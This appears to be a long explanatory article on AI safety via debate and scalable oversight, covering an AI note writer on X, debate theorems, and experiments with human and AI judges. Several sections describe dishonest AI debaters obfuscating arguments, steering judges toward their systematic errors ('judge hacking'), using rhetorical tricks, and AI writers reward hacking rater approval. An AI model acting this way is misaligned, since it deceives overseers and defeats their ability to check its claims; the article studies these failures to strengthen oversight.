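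Most of these steps save volunteers' time. Miller and colleagues report that their AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of all ratings. But these steps also reward whatever raters approve of, including confident errors they miss. This is the reward hacking problem from RLHF, with X's volunteers as the raters. Human note writers also want approval, but few can draft thousands of notes a month and learn from the results.

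Other features of the system favor accuracy. One filter compares images in the post with images in the cited source, and the writer can decline to propose a note if the evidence is weak. Raters can also open the sources, so a high approval rate may well accompany high accuracy. But Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and reach, and did not check whether the notes were true.

In the ratings that Li and Bakker collected, volunteers who criticised a note marked it as incorrect in 24.0% of cases for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI notes therefore got better ratings without seeming any more accurate to the people who criticised them. However, those volunteers could only report errors they noticed. To find the others, specialists would have to check a random sample of displayed AI notes, which they could do with the data X already publishes.

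## What theory proves about debate before a limited judge

Volunteers on X can reject only the errors they notice. In a debate, a second AI system, as capable as the first, has a reason to point out errors that the judge would miss. Computer scientists have worked out when this would guarantee the right verdict; the answer depends on the kind of claim in dispute and on what the judge can do reliably.

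### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train the systems by having them debate copies of themselves, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves.

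In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's proposal would choose Bali, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would choose Alaska. The debate should therefore continue until one side can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide earlier.

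This debate stays short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest, including how the beaches and the weather compare. If both sides play as well as possible, that line is evidence about all the others, because a side with a better line would have used it.

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper presents the claim as a hypothesis that experiments must test in each setting.

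### What a limited judge could settle

To see how much debate could achieve in principle, the researchers replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Such a program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*². Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, grows much faster. When *n* is 50, *n*² is 2,500, but 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion.

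Working alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. In a debate, Bob can reply, so Alice wins if there is a statement *x* such that, whatever reply *y* Bob makes, the judge sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever" to that condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play before a suitable judge settles every problem in the class PSPACE.

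PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a program can reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. One example is working out which player would win with perfect play from a given position in a board game with a limited number of moves. There are too many possible continuations to write down, but a program can explore them one at a time and store only the current one.

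The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. If Bob exposes a flaw in Alice's argument, her claim could still be true, because only a perfect player is certain to use a sound argument when one exists.

The paper's own experiment was much simpler. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, revealing pixels to a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But a follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, found that debate did barely better than averaging the classifier's answers over random selections of pixels. Debate's gains in such tasks may therefore have little to do with the mechanism in the theorem.

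### A dispute over 1,024 steps

That mechanism is easiest to see in a long calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a starting number and on a rule for turning each number into the next. Alice claims to know the result after 1,024 steps, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step.

Alice has to state the result halfway through. If Bob accepts it, the error must be in the second half, and if he rejects it, the error must be in the first. They then repeat this with the disputed half. The table shows what happens if Alice's first mistake is at step 700.

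| Round | Alice gives the result after step | Bob's response | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | rejects | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | accepts | 699 to 700 |
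| 10 | 699 | accepts | 700 |

After ten rounds, the two sides agree on the result after step 699 and disagree about step 700. The judge applies the rule once and sees that Alice is wrong.

In every round, the two sides agree about the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about its end, so one of them must have made an error in it. If Alice had been right from the beginning, Bob could still have objected, but the last step would have supported her. Each extra round doubles the length of calculation the judge can settle, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million steps, and 30 for about a billion.

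The debaters have to do much more work than the judge. Bob can respond correctly only if he knows the right result at each midpoint, so he must be able to do the whole calculation himself. This version also requires every step to have one definite result, with no randomness.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at. A bit is a single yes-or-no unit of information.

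They use a method called cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had described in an account of research at OpenAI in 2019. Alice writes out her entire calculation, and Bob points to one entry that he says is wrong. Suppose the calculation consists of 1,048,576 elementary operations, each with two inputs. Bob needs 20 bits to identify one of them, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads those 20 bits, the result that Alice gave for that operation, and its two inputs. In general, for a calculation with *s* operations, she reads at most

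log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, which here is 23.

The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. After a long debate, Alice can write out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to one that is wrong. The researchers use this to prove that the judge needs to read only about log *n* bits, up to a constant factor, for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each length of question. The judge can't do much better. If she reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, there are only about a million places where she might look, so a verdict that depends on more facts than that requires her to read more bits.

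These results measure how much the judge reads, not human effort. In the example, 20 of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, and the other three require no expertise. Alice still has to write out a million entries, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) credit Barnes with describing it in 2020 and note that such arguments had arisen naturally in earlier practical work on debate.

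Their example uses prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Bob doesn't know this, but he knows the number isn't prime, because a quick test can show that without finding a factor. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual factor.

Bob knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to find a factor to say which one. Nobody knows a quick way to do this for numbers of this size, and some widely used encryption depends on its difficulty. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range she is right about. She then splits that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but her strategy doesn't require it.

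The judge cannot distinguish this debate from one in which the number is prime and Alice is honest. A long argument for a contested claim can create the same difficulty. A critic may have good reason to think that a chain of 200 estimates contains an error, because its conclusion is absurd, but be unable to say which estimate is wrong.

One response is to reduce the number of steps the honest side needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. The protocols also allow for AI systems whose behaviour involves chance.

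The drawback is that Alice has to write out her full argument in a form that people could check. If she had written a computer program, for instance, she would have to document how and why every piece of it works. This avoids obfuscation, but it limits debate to claims whose full justification is short enough to write down. It also loses the main advantage of the halving game, which is that the debaters spell out only the part in dispute. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, natural attempts to restore that advantage bring back the obfuscation problem.

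### Making the liar find the flaw

Prover-estimator debate still splits claims but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. She gains only if Bob was wrong in the direction she named.

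In the prime-number example, Bob can assume that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each range a 90% chance of being empty while remaining certain that Alice's overall claim is false. Alice has to find a range where he is badly wrong. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, she will usually pick an empty range, where the true probability is 100% and Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range in the same way, she gains almost nothing, because his error in the next round will be at most 1 point.

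Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do well on average against any dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers. But their bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few sub-claims.

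The protocol can also reject true claims. A dishonest Bob can express a little doubt about each of many sub-claims, and these doubts can add up to a large doubt about the whole claim. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that can withstand these small doubts, and she must be able to answer every question the argument raises. If every argument for a true claim is too delicate, she loses. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a delicate honest argument from an obfuscated one.

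They call the property that Alice's argument needs stability. Suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that the overall verdict is wrong is never more than

*ρ* × *ε*

however the errors coincide. A small *ρ* means a sturdy argument.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Highest chance of a wrong verdict if each sub-claim has a 1% chance of being wrong |
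|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 1 of 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Most studies support the claim, by 66 to 33 | 17 of 66 | about 4 | about 4% |
| Most studies support the claim, by 50 to 49 | 1 of 50 | 50 | 50% |

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later joined as authors. The July 2026 version is the one to rely on.

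### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, he wins. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues with it.

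Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support her claim, and everyone agrees that a majority would settle it. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of exposing an error, and checking ten raises the chance to about 95%. If she had claimed a majority of 50 to 49 instead, one false entry could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

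Checking a paper may itself require splitting it into smaller claims. If Alice's argument has *d* levels, each with sensitivity *ρ*, one run of the protocol has at least a 1/*ρᵈ* chance of catching a lie. With three levels and a *ρ* of 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch her 95% of the time. If she split every claim into 99 parts, a complete check would cover 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

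The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not just on average. Each side also does best by being honest, whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The researchers prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the judge only as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how she reaches them, so further progress would require a theory of human judgement.

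### A judge who makes mistakes

All of these proofs end with a person answering a small question. Zhang and colleagues point out that the theory treats that person's answers as correct by definition. Their model drops this assumption and allows for the person making mistakes when carrying out a check. The model covers a person questioning a single AI system, but the same problem affects the judge of a debate.

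Consider again the organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, and she checks requirements at random and rejects the schedule as soon as one fails. She never misses a real conflict, but in 1% of checks she sees one that isn't there.

| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a bad schedule | Chance of accepting a good schedule |
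|---|---|---|
| 29 | less than 5% | 75% |
| 58 | less than 0.3% | 56% |

(The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the checks as independent.) More checks protect her from false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If her time is limited, she gives each check less attention. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which several small checks are still more reliable than one large one. The small checks have to be much easier to carry out, or splitting the work makes the review worse.

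Even a short step in an argument can be hard to judge out of context. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones, because several people can answer the same question. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models a person as a source of noisy answers and overcomes the noise by asking often enough. When people are systematically wrong, repetition doesn't help, and for his safety argument Irving has to assume that the debate as a whole, including its rules and the judges' training, gives an acceptable result despite their errors.

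A dishonest debater makes this assumption much harder to satisfy. Suppose a judge answers 99% of small questions correctly, and an argument contains 1,000 of them. If the debate ended on one at random, she would be wrong 1% of the time. But she gets about ten of them wrong, and the dishonest debater may be able to steer the debate to one of those.

For example, a judge might believe that a mask can't stop any particle smaller than the gaps in its fabric. This is false, because fibres also catch many smaller particles that drift into them. If Alice argues that masks are useless, she wants the debate to end on this point. Bob can explain the mistake, but if the judge doesn't believe him, Alice wins the debate with a false claim.

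In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debate is open to this kind of exploitation whenever judges make systematic errors. He later called it judge hacking in a paper with Witte and Akata. According to the summary of that paper in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater could steer her towards is crucial, rather than her average accuracy.

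The threat may also arise in practice. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default result of debate training when developers don't restrict the players.

### When juries help

Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If each juror has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 jurors is right 92% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each juror with only a 40% chance of being right on a particular question, the majority is right only 25% of the time. A larger jury would do worse. A debater who knew about the misconception would steer the debate toward that question.

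Early tests fit this theory. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of people who voted were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate, as 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The same study also used AI models as jurors and gave some of them false beliefs through their instructions. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, minority jurors who held the right answer gave it up in 16.5% of cases, while those who held a wrong answer switched to the right one in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

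Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly the errors of AI jurors correlate, on a scale where 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. For juries made up of one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark. By the usual formula for averaging correlated votes, seven such jurors are worth

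7 / (1 + 6 × 0.95) ≈ 1.04

independent ones. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. This is Goldman's guru and his followers again, with numbers attached.

### Questions that don't split into easy parts

Even a careful, unbiased jury needs a question it can answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that some research questions about whether an AI system is safe don't split into such questions. One sub-question might be how relevant a particular experiment is to the system's behaviour in use, and experts can disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers say it is an open question how often this happens.

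Combining the answers is also difficult, because each study in a body of research changes the probability of the conclusion by an amount that depends on the other studies. In the calculation, by contrast, everyone knows the rule that links one step to the next, and one wrong step makes the result unreliable.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each of ten studies would double those odds on its own. If the studies are independent, together they raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten depend on the same questionable assumption, they may count for little more than one study, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1, or 67%. Bob could confirm that every study reports its results correctly, but the dispute is about how much the studies overlap, which he can't determine from any single study.

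Stability protects against some of this, because its limit on the chance of a wrong verdict holds even if errors coincide. But when *ρ* is 4, the limit reaches 100% once each study has a 25% chance of being wrong, which is not unusual in a disputed field. The proofs also require everyone to agree in advance on a rule for combining the sub-claims, such as a majority vote among studies, and specialists often disagree about that rule. Some would let one large randomised trial outweigh ten weaker studies, while others would question whether the trial applies to the population in question.

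### Which contested claims resemble the calculation

The claim that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes closely resembles the calculation. The total is a sum of recorded numbers, so a dispute about it can end at one entry that anyone can look up. A similar lookup can settle whether a study reports the result that a chatbot attributes to it, or whether a photograph appeared online before the event it supposedly shows. For these claims, a debate could reduce a long argument to a check that needs little expertise. But the theorems about debate only cover judges who want to give the right answer, and X's raters could not agree on the notes about Pratt.

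The claim that a well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles is less like a sum, but it could still suit debate. Many laboratories can measure filtration directly. If most of their tests agree by a wide margin, the argument can hold even if several are bad, and checking a sample would probably expose a false account of the whole set. A judge would need help to understand a test, but specialists broadly agree on what makes one sound.

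The effect of mask mandates on infections across whole populations is a different kind of question. The evidence consists of many imperfect comparisons between places that also differed in other ways, and researchers who analyse the same data can overlook the same problems. A debate could usefully reveal that one side had misquoted a study or left out an important one. But even after both sides had corrected all such errors, the judge would still have to decide how much weight each study deserves, and specialists disagree about that.

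## Experiments with debate before human judges

The theorems about debate assume the debaters play perfectly and the judge answers small questions correctly. Experiments can drop both assumptions and measure how often a human judge picks the answer that researchers know is right.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters knew the story and the judge did not, which imitates the gap between an expert and a layperson. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues showed people arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Neither one nor two rounds of argument made people more accurate.

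Later experiments were more successful. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that skill at arguing helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

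These experiments relied on information asymmetry, meaning the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could trust that verified quotations were genuine. Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned her ship. One debater says she was fleeing arrest and quotes a line in which she reads a warrant. The other quotes the next line, which shows that the warrant was for her brother. The judge can then reject the first answer without having read the story.

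Quotation works well here because the text of the story settles what happened in it. Few real disputes have such a text. A debater who claims that masks don't work can quote a review of trials accurately, but this proves only what is in the review. The opponent can quote another review with the opposite conclusion, and the judge then has to decide which one is better, which takes training that quotations can't give her.

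### Judges with strong views on Covid-19

Judges of real disputes also tend to have opinions already. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Participants judged each claim alone, then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then judged it again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with relevant sources to cite. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

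| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The two groups were about equally accurate before they had help. A person can be right about masks in general and still misjudge a specific claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

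Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics equally, by about seven points. The paper's summary describes the improvement as greatest for the mainstream group, but debate's lead over consultancy was larger there only because consultancy made that group worse and the sceptics better. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept it 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. Sceptics may be slower to accept what an apparent authority tells them. But debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy among sceptics could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups once the analysis allows for each person having judged several claims.

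Debate also improved calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

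The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also covers claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead was presumably smaller on climate claims, since the Covid-19 claims account for the top of that range.

The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge. Without special instructions, it was right after 69.8% of the Covid-19 debates, about as often as people. When they told it to play a person with the age, politics and Covid-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% if they did not. They suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI.

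It isn't clear why the personas made GPT-4o more accurate. If they had made it judge like the people it was imitating, it should have scored about 70%. In debates, the personas didn't increase its agreement with the human judges, which was 66.1% with a persona and 67.9% without one.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that, unlike Covid-19, few people follow, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, set a record by producing 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction.

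Each participant judged one pair, either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then judged the pair again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, and neither had a private text to quote.

| What participants saw | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
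| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, including people who later joined a discussion (324 people) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |

(The paper's percentages imply the counts, and the last row combines three of its groups.)

The paper's main result is that the score rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). But with only 92 people, neither figure differs reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval around the final score is about 47% to 68%.

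The low starting point makes the rise look more impressive than it is. About half of the participants held a false belief about the topic in general, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the researchers had written the false statements to fit such beliefs. These participants were right only 20% of the time before the debate. Someone that badly misinformed can improve just by becoming unsure. If all 92 people had switched to guessing, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone is more than half of the measured gain.

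Guessing cannot explain the whole result, though, because it would have changed right and wrong answers equally often. After the debates, people changed 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. Another 232 people read a debate and judged it alone before taking part in a discussion. With them included, people started at about 50% correct, then corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 16% of their right ones. Their final score of 58.6% is reliably better than guessing, and their gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the smaller sample's 16 points.

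Consultancy changed people's minds even more often, but in no useful direction. They abandoned right answers slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones.

The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The paper relies on one change being statistically significant and the other not, which does not test the difference between them. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.75% are about 1.2 standard errors apart, so chance could easily explain that gap. The changes in score differ by more (18.8 points, or about 2.1 standard errors), but the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. Including all 324 people who read a debate reduces that difference to 12.7 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Debate probably helped more, but the experiment is too small to be sure.

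The paper gives the total number of participants as 507, but the group sizes stated or implied in its tables add up to 493. No domain expert checked the statements. The researchers treat as true the statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but many specialists would dispute this for whole working organs such as kidneys.

### Learning about the topic, or only about the claim

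Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on other questions about them. To test this, Carro and colleagues gave 89 people a debate about one claim, then asked them about a different claim on the same topic. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people asked about the debated claim.

The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims, but the result is compatible with both full transfer and very little. The 95% interval around the difference runs from 13.3 points worse on the new claim to 15 points better, and a loss of 13.3 points would cancel most of the 16.3-point gain from debate.

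### Confidence and voting

On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though consultancy had not made them more accurate. Someone who feels much surer after talking to one AI may therefore be no more accurate than before.

After a debate, however, confidence helped predict whether people were right. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more, 75% were right. They made up just over a quarter of the sample, so a developer who used only their verdicts would get more accurate answers but lose most of the judgements.

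Majority votes by groups of three judges were right 62.5% of the time, which is about what arithmetic predicts. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right

0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 ≈ 63%

of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure to 65.3%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had never met, which may have helped to keep their errors independent. Discussion, which left accuracy almost unchanged, also made people more confident.

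### AI judges of the same debates

The researchers gave the same debates to AI models that are less capable than the debaters, according to standard benchmarks. These are the results for six models that had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
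| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, probably from their training text, so a debate could do little to improve their answers and could lead them to abandon correct ones. Gemma did no better than chance after reading arguments from a much stronger model.

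To create judges who started out wrong, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic. Results varied even more among these judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But the models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

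Requiring panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the true belief.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

All of these debaters argued as well as they could without special tricks. A debater trained to win might learn tricks that work whether or not its side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested four of them:

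- *anchoring*, which gives prominence to a piece of information early on
- *verbosity*, which makes the argument longer
- *fallacies*, such as attacking a position that the opponent doesn't hold
- *jargon*, which makes the argument sound more expert

One experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read a debate without having read the story, then said who was guilty. In some debates neither debater used a trick, and in the others only one did, either the one accusing the culprit or the one accusing the innocent suspect.

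The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would normally win half of its debates would win about 59% when it used a trick and about 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The verbose debaters had received an additional reason to support their case, so part of their advantage may have come from better arguments.

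The way the researchers selected the debates probably made the tricks look more powerful. Before showing the debates to people, they tested them on six AI models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on an AI judge. This selection may still resemble training, which also keeps whatever works.

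The other, more important feature is that the researchers added each trick by rewriting one side's arguments and leaving the opponent's text unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the trick. A real debater could have pointed out a fallacy or said that the jargon added nothing. The experiment shows that people are open to such tricks when nobody points them out, but it doesn't show how well debate would protect them.

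After giving their verdicts, only 30% of participants correctly said which side had used a trick. Those participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but they may also have decided afterwards that the side they had rejected was the manipulative one.

Participants were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may explain the difference, but the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier to solve.

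### Reviewers who know what the AI thinks

In a debate, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. In everyday use, people usually do know, because they have asked the AI a question and are deciding whether to believe its reply. Knowing the AI's answer can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

An AI critic can help such a reviewer by pointing out flaws in an answer without arguing for a different one. Saunders and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs in computer code as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. A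 reviewer can compare a summary with its source or run a piece of code, but has no such check for many factual claims.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tried something similar with questions that were harder to check. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

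The guidance didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

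Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%

A person who ends up almost certain has learned much less than she thinks. The guidance probably did little to improve the search. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

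### What debate has to beat

Whether debate looks useful depends on what researchers compare it with. The easiest baseline to beat is people judging without help, since any fairly reliable source of information should improve their judgement.

Consultancy is a better comparison, because it also gives the judge an articulate AI. But the consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and most chatbots are more accurate than that. The results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better one. Their judges ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. If the AI is right with probability *a*, consultancy should therefore give a score of

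0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

A person who accepts every verdict scores *a*. Debate always presents both sides, so its score need not depend on *a*.

| How often the AI is right | Accept every verdict | Question the AI, then decide | Judge a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

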